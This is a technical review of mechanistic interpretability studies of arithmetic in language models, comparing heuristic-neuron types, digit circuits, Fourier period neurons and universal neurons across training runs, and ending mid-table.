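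They then checked whether these parts were enough, by fixing everything outside them (the circuit) at its average activation. They scored the result with a measure called faithfulness:

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the correct answer's logit divided by the largest logit, so it is 1 when the model answers correctly. If NL were 0.20 with everything fixed at its average and 0.968 with the circuit running, F would be 0.96, which is the reported average across the four operators. An F of 0.96 doesn't mean that the model gets 96% of the answers right, because the model is still wrong when the correct answer's logit is 96.8% of the largest one.

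Nikankin and colleagues then tested single neurons in the same way. The 200 most important neurons in each of the 16 later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough for high faithfulness, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operator. On average, two operators shared 54% of the neurons on their combined list, so the researchers sorted the neurons separately for each operator. A neuron can therefore have one type in addition and another in subtraction.

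### How a neuron gets its type

Nikankin and colleagues first looked at plots of neuron activation against the two operands (the numbers in the problem). Many plots showed clear stripes, blocks or grids, which the researchers used to define five kinds of rule. The first three require either operand or the result to lie in a range, leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or match a digit pattern, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units. The fourth requires the two operands to be equal. The fifth, for division only, requires the result to be one of two to four listed values.

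The software then compares each neuron with each rule:

1. It records the neuron's activation at the "=" sign on every valid problem with operands from 0 to 300.
2. For a rule about the result, it multiplies each activation by the amount that the neuron's output direction adds to the logit of that problem's correct answer. The product measures how much the neuron helps on that problem. For a rule about one operand, it uses the activation alone, because such neurons often pass information to later layers and don't promote an answer directly.
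3. It counts the problems that fit the rule, k, and takes the k problems on which the neuron's value is highest.
4. It divides the number of problems on both lists by k. If this overlap is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the type.

A neuron can have several types, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons got at least one. Each neuron could qualify in many ways, since the permitted remainders alone give 83 rules, or 249 when applied separately to the first operand, the second operand and the result.

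### How much overlap to expect by chance

If a neuron's activations are unrelated to a rule, the k problems that activate it most are effectively a random draw from all N valid problems. On average, the rule will cover the same share of these k problems as it does of all valid problems, so the overlap expected by chance is k/N.

Subtraction with operands from 0 to 300 and no negative results gives N = 301 × 302 / 2 = 45,451 problems. The first operand is even in 151² = 22,801 of them. A result of r occurs in 301 − r problems, so results from 150 to 180 occur in 151 + 150 + … + 121 = 4,216 problems. The last column below shows where the 0.6 threshold falls on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect match.

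| Rule for subtraction | Overlap by chance | Position of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First operand from 200 to 300 | 0.56 | 10% |
| First operand even | 0.50 | 20% |
| Result ends in 8 | 0.10 | 56% |
| Result from 150 to 180 | 0.09 | 56% |

The same threshold is therefore easier to meet for broad rules than for narrow ones. For example, a neuron can count as a detector of even numbers when 40% of the problems that activate it most strongly start with an odd number.

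Random activations would almost never reach 0.6 on any of these rules, because with thousands of problems the overlap stays close to its average. The main risk is that a neuron follows a different pattern from the one in its label. Suppose a neuron fires strongly only when the first operand is a multiple of 4, and its activations on all other problems are noise. Multiples of 4 fill about half of its k strongest problems, and a third of the rest are even by chance. The overlap with "first operand even" is then about 0.67, so the neuron gets that type even though it responds to only half of the even numbers.

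Neighbouring ranges cause a similar problem. A neuron tuned to results from 160 to 190 has an overlap of about 0.65 with each of the rules for 150 to 180 and 170 to 200, so it would get all three types. The number of types in a model is therefore a poor guide to how many distinct kinds of neuron it has.

A neuron that responds to both operands can also pass or miss the threshold arbitrarily. One neuron in layer 17 has two types for addition because it responds when either operand leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5. If a neuron responds equally to two such conditions, one on each operand, its strongest problems are those that meet both, followed by equal numbers of problems that meet only the first or only the second. Its overlap with each rule is (1 + p)/2, where p is the share of numbers that meet the condition. With p = 1/5, the overlap is 0.6, exactly at the threshold. With p = 1/10,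 as for "first operand ends in 6" and "second operand ends in 9", the overlap is 0.55, and the neuron gets neither type.

Nikankin and colleagues had no list of true types to check against, so they chose the 0.6 threshold by estimating by hand how many matches were false or missed. A useful baseline for the 91% would be the share of unimportant neurons that also get a type. One could also correct for chance by setting each rule's threshold separately, for example halfway between its chance overlap and 1, which would be about 0.75 for even numbers and 0.55 for results from 150 to 180.

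### Removing types and removing a prompt's neurons

The causal tests don't depend on the threshold being right in every case. For each type, Nikankin and colleagues drew 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that didn't, then set all the neurons of that type to zero. Accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, on the problems that fit the rule and by less on the others, so the damage was at least partly specific to the rule.

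For rules about the result, this specificity is partly built in because the matching procedure selects neurons that raise the correct answer's logit on problems that fit the rule. Removing those neurons should therefore hurt performance on those problems most. The test is more independent for rules about one operand, because the procedure matches neurons to these rules using only activations.

Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Some neurons don't fire on every problem that fits their rule. Each problem also depends on several heuristic types, so the others still support the right answer when one is removed.

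In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues therefore removed neurons of several types at once. For each prompt, they listed the types that fit its operands and result, then removed the neurons that best matched those types. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from unrelated types. So the types help predict which neurons the model needs for a given problem, even though the researchers chose the neurons without seeing how an intervention changed the model's behaviour on that problem.

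However, the comparison was slightly uneven because the targeted neurons were the best matches for their types, while the controls were a random sample from the unrelated types. Neurons that match their type closely may have larger effects in general. Using the best matches from the unrelated types as controls would remove this difference.

As with supernodes, removing a whole group of neurons can't show that its members are interchangeable. But neurons don't have to be interchangeable to form a bag of heuristics, because each one adds its own contribution to the answer.

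### Errors from weak contributions

Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered two reasons why a bag of heuristics might fail on a problem. Too few neurons might have rules that fit the problem, or the neurons that do might contribute too little, either because they don't fire when they should or because their output directions barely promote the correct answer.

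On average, more neurons had heuristics that matched the problem across 50 problems that the model got wrong than across 50 that it got right, so a shortage of heuristics can't explain the errors. But the matching neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly higher on the problems that the model got right. The count and the contribution can differ because a neuron may match a problem without activating on it. For example, an even-number neuron that matches "226-68=" but doesn't activate adds to the count but not to the logit of 158.

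Weak contributions are therefore the better of the two explanations, although the difference was small. The total for the correct answer is also not enough to predict whether the model answers correctly, because that depends on the logits of the wrong answers too. If the correct answer is 158 and the neurons add 10 to its logit but 11 to that of 168, the model answers wrongly. With totals of 8 and 6, it would answer correctly. Measuring the gap between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer would test the explanation more directly.

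### The same neurons during training

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the types in earlier versions of Pythia 6.9B, using its public training checkpoints. They checked every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000. Of the neurons that had a type at the end of training, the share that already had that type rose gradually. On average, the neurons that would keep their types accounted for 79% of the total effect of all typed neurons at a checkpoint.

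Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while removing random typed neurons had a much smaller effect. This suggests that the heuristics didn't replace an earlier method during this period, but the evidence doesn't cover training before step 23,000.

Pythia is also poor at arithmetic, and its final version gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, because the answer is 0 in half of the valid problems. The experiments on removing neurons used only problems that the model had answered correctly, which for subtraction are a small and perhaps unusual sample. All the checkpoints come from one training run, so types that are stable over time could still differ between seeds.

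### Rules that people chose

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers "often impose human abstractions onto models", and that their own types have this problem. People looked at the plots and decided which patterns counted as rules. They could not identify a pattern in the 9% of neurons without a type, but these neurons also matter to the answers and may follow rules that are hard to see in a plot.

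Other criteria produce different groups. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, group neurons by the answer digit they affect, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) groups them by the period at which their responses repeat. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, ask whether heuristic neurons keep their roles when a problem is written in words or code. Researchers can also define candidate rules from the task before examining the model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for comparisons of quantities, and notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

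### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues made the same kind of plot for transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", covering all 10,000 additions with operands from 0 to 99. Within that range, the plot completely describes when a feature fires, which would be impossible for a feature about a topic such as Texas.

They labelled the features by hand and found three kinds. Input features respond to a property of one operand. Lookup-table features respond to a combination of the two operands, and sum features respond to a property of the result. Most of the graph consists of two parallel paths:

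| Kind of feature | Last-digit path | Rough-size path |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | About 30; about 59 |
| Lookup table | Ends in 6 + ends in 9 | About 36 + about 60 |
| Sum | Ends in 5 | About 92 |

A third path has intermediate precision. The paths meet near the end, where the answer must be close to 92 and end in 5. The only such number within five of 92 is 95, so two imprecise results can give an exact answer.

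Ameisen and colleagues tested the separation between the last-digit and rough-size paths by pushing groups of features below zero, as in the acronym experiment. Suppressing the last-digit input features suppressed later features on that path but left the rough-size path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size input features had the opposite effect.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98. When they suppressed the "ends in 9" features instead, it answered 91. Both times the last digit changed while the 9 in the tens place stayed correct, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to cause twice. That pattern is more reliable evidence than the new last digits themselves, which Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining digit to itself,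 but in the second case 6 + 6 would have given 92, not 91.

### Why the model needs an intermediate step

Lookup-table features may seem unnecessary, since the input features already contain both operands. Ameisen and colleagues explain them with what they call the parallelogram constraint. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. If information about the two operands arrives separately, the total for a + b is

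f(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c

where p and q are the contributions of the two operands, and the constant c is chosen so that the feature fires when f is positive. For any four numbers,

f(x, y) + f(z, w) = f(x, w) + f(z, y)

because both sides contain the same terms. If both values on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too.

A feature of this kind that fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no single feature of this kind can detect a sum of 5 directly from the operands.

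A lookup feature avoids the problem. If the feature for 6 + 9 fires on 16 + 29 and 36 + 59, the constraint requires it to fire on 16 + 59 or 36 + 29 as well. It should fire on both anyway, because they also add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can collect the outputs of the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on.

By the same argument, an exact table needs a separate feature for each of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits. Two different pairs with the same total, such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, can't share a feature, because it would also have to fire on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9. A model can use fewer features if some fire on wrong pairs and others correct the errors, so the constraint requires an intermediate step but not this particular table.

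The constraint assumes that the operands arrive separately, which Nikankin and colleagues found to be true in Llama 3 8B. The circuit worked just as well when they stopped the operand positions from receiving information from earlier positions. Each of the main attention heads therefore brings information about only one operand to the "=" sign.

But Llama's neurons don't have a single threshold. They are gated, which means that each one computes two weighted sums, passes one of them through a function σ, and multiplies the results. Suppose that σ simply replaces negative values with zero, and that a neuron for the subtraction a − b computes

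σ(a − b − 150) × (180 − (a − b))

For 226 − 68, this is 8 × 22 = 176. For a result of 100 it is zero, and for a result of 200 it is 50 × (−20) = −1,000. The neuron is positive only when the result is between 150 and 180, so it detects that range in one step, without earlier lookup neurons. The ordinary neurons in Pythia and GPT-J, another model in the study, can't do this. If this limitation shapes what models learn, we would expect neurons for ranges of results to depend on intermediate neurons more often in Pythia than in Llama.

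### A bag or a graph

Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as an unordered combination. Ameisen and colleagues prefer the phrase "graph of heuristics", because they found that simple rules about the operands feed into rules about the result, which combine into more precise ones. In the experiment, removing the "ends in 6" features also reduced the activity of the lookup and sum features that depend on them. In an unordered combination, it would have eliminated only the removed features' own contribution to the answer.

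The connections aren't specific to 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues also calculated the direct weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. Such weights are usually hard to interpret because many link features that never fire together. When they included only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 additions, most connections made sense. Nearly all the features represented only part of the solution until the very last layers.

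The two descriptions conflict less than their names suggest, because the matching procedure tests each neuron on its own and so can't find an order among them. Nikankin and colleagues also noticed that neurons responding to one operand often prepare information for later layers, which implies some order.

Their list of rules would also have made lookup neurons hard to find. Apart from the rule for equal operands, each rule concerns only the first operand, the second operand or the result. A neuron that fires only when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 fires on about 1% of additions. The rules "first operand ends in 6" and "result ends in 5" each cover about 10%, so even with some matches by chance, the neuron's overlap with either is only about 0.18, too low for it to be assigned either type. The absence of a lookup type in Llama is therefore not evidence that Llama has no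 lookup neurons.

### Architecture, training and labels

The architecture requires an intermediate step between the operands and an exact sum, at least when each unit has one threshold. This is an unusually strong reason to treat a category as real, but it applies most directly to the transcoder, whose features are subject to the constraint whether or not the neurons they approximate are. If Claude 3.5 Haiku has gated neurons like Llama's, some lookup features could be steps that the transcoder needs and the model doesn't. Pushing the "6 + 9" lookup features below zero spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, which shows that the model uses the information they carry, but not that it computes this information in a separate step.

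Nothing in the architecture requires separate paths for the last digit and the rough size, so the model must have learned this division in training. The suppression experiments are good evidence for the division. Ameisen and colleagues found similar but less precise features in their 18-layer model, which gets 98.6% of these additions right, compared with 100% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikankin and colleagues found rules for last digits and for ranges in Llama, using neurons instead of transcoder features. These findings aren't fully independent, since the later study adopted the earlier one's plots and its authors knew which patterns to expect.

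The finer categories depend much more on the people who named them. The range 150 to 180 is a type because the list contains widths of 10, 30, 50 and 100, and a neuron that responds most to 105 to 205 is labelled "100 to 200". In the addition graph, Ameisen and colleagues had trouble telling apart rough-size features of different scales when labelling them from ordinary text. Plots over every problem show these differences clearly, but the analyst still has to decide whether to group a feature for sums near 92 with one for sums near 90.

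## Rival ways to group arithmetic neurons

Sorting arithmetic neurons by digit, period or form of input can give different groups from sorting them by heuristic type, but some of these schemes differ only in how they describe a neuron. To find out which scheme matches the model's computation, we need interventions for which the schemes predict different results.

### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

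Llama 3 8B reads "347" as a single token. Baeumel and colleagues asked whether it still adds such numbers digit by digit. They recorded its neurons on 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers without carries. For each digit position, they grouped the problems by the pair of digits to be added. In the units position, for example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 belong together because both involve 7 + 1. Each neuron then gets a Fisher score for each position:

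F = variation between the groups' average activations / variation within the groups

A score of 0.5 means the digit pair accounts for a third of the neuron's variation, since 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. Without carries there are 55 possible pairs in the units position, so a neuron unrelated to the units digits would score about 54/945, or 0.06. The circuit for each digit position consists of the neurons that score above a threshold. Baeumel and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the ones that worked best in their interventions, which were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds.

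Together, these circuits contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers, whereas the search for heuristic types used only about 1.5% of each layer. At thresholds of 0.7 or more, the circuits share less than 2% of their neurons, which Baeumel and colleagues take as a sign of separate processing. Part of this separation follows from how the neurons are scored. If the digits in different positions vary independently, two positions cannot each account for more than half of a neuron's variation, so no neuron can score above 1 for both.

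The interventions are better evidence. Baeumel and colleagues took pairs of problems, such as 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685, and copied one circuit's activations from the second problem into the first. Copying the units circuit should change 579 to 575, and copying the hundreds circuit should change it to 679. The model gave exactly the expected answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. They found the same pattern in OLMo 2 7B and, with smaller effects, in Llama 3 70B.

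They didn't report a comparison with random neurons, but the three circuits serve as controls for one another, because each mainly changed its own digit. The separation isn't complete. Copying the units circuit also raised, by about 11 percentage points, the probability that the tens and units digits would both change. In all three cases, another 25 to 30 percentage points of probability went to answers that don't combine the digits of the two results.

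### Heuristics as fragments of digit circuits

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of these circuits. They plotted the activations of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each position in each layer from 15 to 24. Many of these neurons followed familiar rules. For example, the units circuit included a neuron that activates for even results, and the hundreds circuit included one that activates for results from 900 to 999. They call this analysis preliminary and don't count how many neurons fit the pattern.

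These two examples were almost bound to turn out as they did, because whether a result is even depends only on the last digits and, without carries, whether it lies in the 900s depends only on the first digits. Rules that involve more than one digit would be a better test. Suppose a neuron fires at a fixed strength whenever the result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which depends on the last two digits. If all pairs of last digits are equally common, the neuron scores 0.5 for the units position, below the threshold of 0.6, and close to zero for the tens. It would therefore belong to no digit circuit, even though it follows a precise rule.

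If the model divides its work by digit, neurons that depend on two digits should be rare. But a neuron in the running example for heuristic types responds to the remainder after division by 50, which depends on two digits. Counting such neurons among the 3,200 with the largest effects would show whether this one is an exception.

### Adding numbers as angles

The second scheme uses Fourier features, which represent a number by its position in a repeating cycle. With a period of T, the number n becomes an angle of 360° × n/T, and the feature consists of the angle's cosine and sine. With a period of 10, each step is 36°, so all numbers with the same last digit have the same angle. The angles for 6 and 8 are 216° and 288°. Their sum is 504°, a full turn plus 144°, which is the angle for 4, the last digit of 6 + 8.

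A network that has only the cosines and sines needs to multiply them to get this result:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 6 and 8, this is (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95), or about −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°.

A network needs several periods because each one fails to separate some numbers clearly. A period of 10 can't distinguish 4 from 14. A period of 100 can, but it puts 14 and 15 only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could confuse them. A period of 2 puts 14 and 15 on opposite sides of the circle.

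Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line for overall size. They proposed a "Clock" account of addition, in which the model rotates the helices for the two operands to make a helix for the sum, then reads the answer from it.

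To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first operand and replaced its activations for that number with a fitted helix for the right one. The helix uses only nine functions of the number, but it raised the right answer's logit by 7.2. The model's actual activations raised it by 8.3, and a general-purpose summary with nine dimensions raised it by 6.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. However, they couldn't isolate the step that multiplies cosines and sines. The helix for the sum was also less important in Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because its gated neurons allow other methods.

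Finding a period in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, so causal tests are essential. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 even in the raw frequencies with which numbers occur in text. They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text as a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The LSTM's number representations had the stronger signal at period 10, but a linear probe could read the last digit only from the transformer's. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports a causal test in which steering activations towards the expected waves improved performance on multiplications and divisions that three models had got wrong.

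### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

*Arithmetic in the Wild* applies the idea to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers began with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model seems to add 6 and 8 in ordinary base 10 and then convert 14 to February, rather than move around a circle of 12 months. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from questions about months into addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

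To find the neurons responsible, the researchers used distributed alignment search to locate 16 dimensions that carry the sum after layer 18. They then measured how much of each neuron's output direction d lies within those dimensions:

ω = |Rd| / |d|

Here R picks out the part of d that lies in the 16 dimensions. The model's running state has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would score about 0.06. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, which left 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. All but one of the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) recovered 17 of the 28 by ranking neurons by their estimated effect on additions.

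The researchers then changed the activations in layer 18 and left the other layers running. For questions that go at most one full cycle forward, and for sums of numbers up to 100, the model's accuracy was:

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 set to zero | The 28 with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
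| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |

Just 0.2% of the layer's neurons account for most of what it contributes to these tasks. When the researchers kept only these neurons, most addition errors came from problems with two large operands. They suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods, which help distinguish numbers that are far apart.

The 28 neurons form six clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers determined each neuron's period from its activations. They also trained probes to find the directions that represent each period and compared these with the neurons' output directions, which gave the same period for every neuron. This is a good result on the separate-measure test, because the selection guaranteed only that the neurons write to the dimensions for the sum, not that they write the period they respond to. Clustering the output directions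 alone also recovered the six groups.

The neurons in a cluster write in different directions on one plane, and their outputs add up to a vector whose angle represents the arithmetic sum. Adding up their activations into a single number would lose this angle, as it would for the features that count characters.

The researchers also steered the model by setting the angles for several periods to those of a chosen number. The model's answers generally changed accordingly, even for months and weekdays, although the probes used to find the directions were trained only on additions. But the steering required ten times the normal strength and failed on some prompts.

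It is still partly unclear how the neurons multiply cosines and sines. A gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons mostly used one sum for each operand, which would help form the products in the formula. But on plain additions, all 28 mixed the operands in both sums.

### Symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues kept the heuristic types but asked whether they depend on how a problem is presented. They gave Llama 3 8B the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each format and operator, they took 100 problems the model had solved and ranked the neurons in each layer from 16 onwards by their effect on the answer. They then looked for neurons that ranked in the top 200 of their layer for all three formats.

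For addition, the three lists had 784 neurons in common, whereas three random lists of the same length would share about one. Disabling the shared neurons impaired the model in every format, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits. But the copied activations come from a run where the model had already found the answer, so they may simply carry that answer over. The experiment shows that later layers can use these neurons in the same way across formats, but it is weaker evidence about why the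 model failed.

To compare the neurons' roles, they classified them separately in each format, using the threshold of 0.6 from the original study. They merged the individual rules into broad types, such as "result in a range" or "remainder of the result". A neuron can have several:

| Operator | Same broad types in all three formats | Expected by chance | Overlap of the three sets of types |
|---|---|---|---|
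| Addition | 54% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Subtraction | 24% | 1% | 0.62 |
| Multiplication | 20% | 2% | 0.65 |
| Division | 25% | 2% | 0.54 |

The last column is the number of types a neuron has in all three formats divided by the number it has in at least one, averaged over neurons. These results cover only the neurons that received a type, which for addition were 594 of the 784.

An exact match is a strict standard for neurons with several types. If a neuron has three types and each has an independent 80% chance of appearing in all formats, all three do so only 51% of the time. But the types are also broad, so a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 400 to 500 in words would count as a match. The roles therefore seem fairly stable across formats, but the study doesn't show that the exact rules are. Comparing each neuron's activations on the same operands in each format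 would test this directly, without a threshold.

### One parity neuron under each scheme

Suppose a neuron fires whenever the result is even. Its heuristic type is "result even", and it belongs to the units circuit because the last digits determine parity. It also has a period of 2. At that period, every even number has an angle of 0° and every odd number an angle of 180°, so the cosine is +1 or −1, the sine is always 0, and the feature represents only parity. If the neuron responds the same way to words and code, it is also form-invariant. These descriptions can all be true at once, and no intervention on this neuron could decide between them.

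The two parity neurons in layer 18 are more specific. One fires only when both operands are even, and the other only when exactly one is even. If the first neuron's remaining activations are noise, its overlap is about 0.67 with each of "result even", "first operand even" and "second operand even". It would therefore get all three heuristic types, although none describes it exactly. Its period of 2 also doesn't distinguish even + even from odd + odd. A table of activations for each pair of digits would show that difference, but the label "units circuit" doesn't.

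When the researchers set both neurons to zero, the model shifted probability towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. Both the Fourier account and the bag of heuristics predict this, because the other neurons still encode roughly where the answer lies. The digit scheme predicts an error in the last digit, but not which digit will replace the right one.

The labels can also conflict. For example, a neuron's activation might follow a wave with a period of 10, most positive on results ending in 0 and most negative on results ending in 5. Its output direction promotes answers ending in 0 and suppresses those ending in 5. When the result ends in 5, the negative activation turns that suppression into promotion, so the neuron helps the right answer as much as it does when the result ends in 0. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure for result types measures this help, so it would label the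 neuron "result divisible by 5". Someone using that label to predict the activation would expect a high value on 25, where the activation is lowest.

### Where the predictions differ

The digit and Fourier schemes can give different predictions for the tens digit when an experimenter changes only the last digit. Baeumel and colleagues copied the units circuit from a problem with a carry, such as 347 + 415 = 762, into 347 + 231 = 578. If the tens digit has its own circuit, the answer should become 572. If the remaining neurons represent the rough size of the result, as long periods would, 582 is more likely because it is 4 away from 578, while 572 is 6 away.

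Answers like 572 gained the most probability, and answers like 582 gained much less. This favours the digit scheme, although the researchers designed the experiment to find out whether the circuits contain carries. The two schemes differ in only about 42% of the possible digit combinations. In most of the others, the answer that keeps the tens digit is also the closer one. Analysing the combinations where the schemes differ separately would give a clearer result. The earlier experiment on 36 + 59 can't distinguish between the schemes, because its wrong answers, 98 and 91, both keep the tens digit of 95 and are also the closest numbers to it with the new last digit.

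Models' natural errors, however, are evidence against column-by-column addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that more than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. A carrying mistake could explain answers that are 10 too low, but these were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. A model that represents long periods imprecisely and short ones accurately could make such errors with or without a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) did find carry errors, but they were most common where a continuous measure of the carry was close to a whole number. This suggests that the model rounds an approximate quantity instead of working through separate columns.

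More selective interventions could help distinguish between these groupings. If the neurons with a period of 10 represent a wave, reversing only those neurons should move the last digit towards the one five steps away. If they detect particular digits, reversing them should mainly suppress the correct digit. Removing only the neurons with a period of 20 should mostly cause errors of 10, because periods of 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish 14 from 24, whereas removing a whole tens circuit could produce any tens digit. The published ablations remove either all 28 neurons or the parity pair, and the steering experiments change several periods at once.

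Grouping neurons by period currently has the best support for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, because two measures agree and a small set of neurons has a large effect. The digit circuits describe how a much larger set of neurons affects the output over ten layers. Both groupings could be right if layer 18 computes the sum with waves and later layers turn it into a particular number.

Differences between the studies make it hard to choose:

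| Scheme | Main model | Layers | Neurons | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic type | Llama 3 8B | 16 later layers | 3,200 per operator | Operands from 0 to 300 |
| Digit | Llama 3 8B | 15–24 | About 60% of each layer | Three-digit numbers, mostly without carries |
| Period | Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 28 | Operands from 1 to 100, and questions about time |
| Form of input | Llama 3 8B | 16 onwards | 784 for addition | Answers below 1,000 in three formats |

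The division into hundreds, tens and units circuits also depends partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens, because this determines what it has to output next. All the Llama models in the table produce an answer below 1,000 as one token, so they have to compute every digit at once. Gemma 2 9B produces one digit at a time. When Gemma was about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, Baeumel and colleagues found a very large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that was also large at first but shrank drastically after a few layers, and no units circuit.

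Researchers could compare the schemes more directly by applying all of them to the same neurons in one model. The last digit alone determines the angles for periods of 2, 5 and 10, so neurons with those periods should belong to the units circuit. The angles for periods of 20, 50 and 100 also depend on the tens digit, so researchers could use neurons with those periods to test whether grouping by digit or by period fits the model better.

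## Neuron families that recur across texts and training runs

Applying several grouping schemes to the same neurons can show which one fits a particular model best, but not whether the groups would reappear if someone retrained the model with a new seed. A group that does reappear is not an artifact of a single run.

To say that a neuron family recurs across training runs, an analyst has to decide how similar two neurons from different networks must be to count as the same. With a loose standard, matches turn up almost anywhere. The runs usually also share training data and architecture, so a family may recur because of those rather than because the network needs it.

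### Curve detectors at ten angles

Much of the early work on neuron families concerned image networks. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Many of its neurons form families that detect the same feature in different orientations, sizes or colours. Ten curve detectors, for example, differ only in the angle of the curve, and the middle layers have many mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts that point left or right.

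A researcher can check a family of this kind by rotating images that activate one curve detector and seeing whether the other detectors respond in turn. They can also check the weights. Detectors for a green-to-purple boundary at various angles all feed a neuron that detects one of these colours surrounded by the other, and the pattern of weights rotates with the angle of the boundary. These outgoing weights are more independent evidence than a neuron's incoming weights, which largely determine what it responds to.

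InceptionV1 applies each detector at every position in the image, so its architecture provides copies at different positions, but the network had to learn the rotated copies during training. Olah and colleagues also trained a similar network in which they forced half the neurons to have 16 rotated copies, and it learned counterparts of the curve detectors and several other families. They report finding at least some families in every network they had studied that learned from natural images.

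Some families have "holes" where a member at the expected angle is missing. In others, the neurons differ in ways that no simple operation on the image produces, as with detectors for short-snouted and long-snouted dogs. Treating such neurons as versions of one thing depends much more on the analyst's judgment.

### Matching neurons across five training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for single neurons that recur across five versions of GPT-2 medium that differ only in their random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most with its own.

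A high correlation isn't enough by itself. If a signal is spread across a whole layer, almost any mixture of the layer's neurons will carry some of it, and a good match says little about individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them, which is roughly a rotation of the layer. They subtracted the second result from the first:

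excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four other models have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.3. Its excess is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. For a second neuron, the two averages are 0.75 and 0.45, so its excess is only 0.30. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, so only the first neuron qualifies, although the second also has close counterparts in every run.

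In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the threshold, compared with 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. The choice of runs to compare matters less, because a neuron with a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all four.

Universal neurons also differ from other neurons on measures that weren't used to match them. They tend to have large weights, and they are usually inactive but occasionally fire very strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The inputs to the other neurons typically follow a bell curve, as a sum of many unrelated signals would.

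### Letters, positions and predictions

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them. Each test divides the tokens in two, such as those with and without a digit, and measures how much of a neuron's variation this division explains. The main families were:

| Family | What a member responds to | Where or how many |
|---|---|---|
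| Single word | One word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
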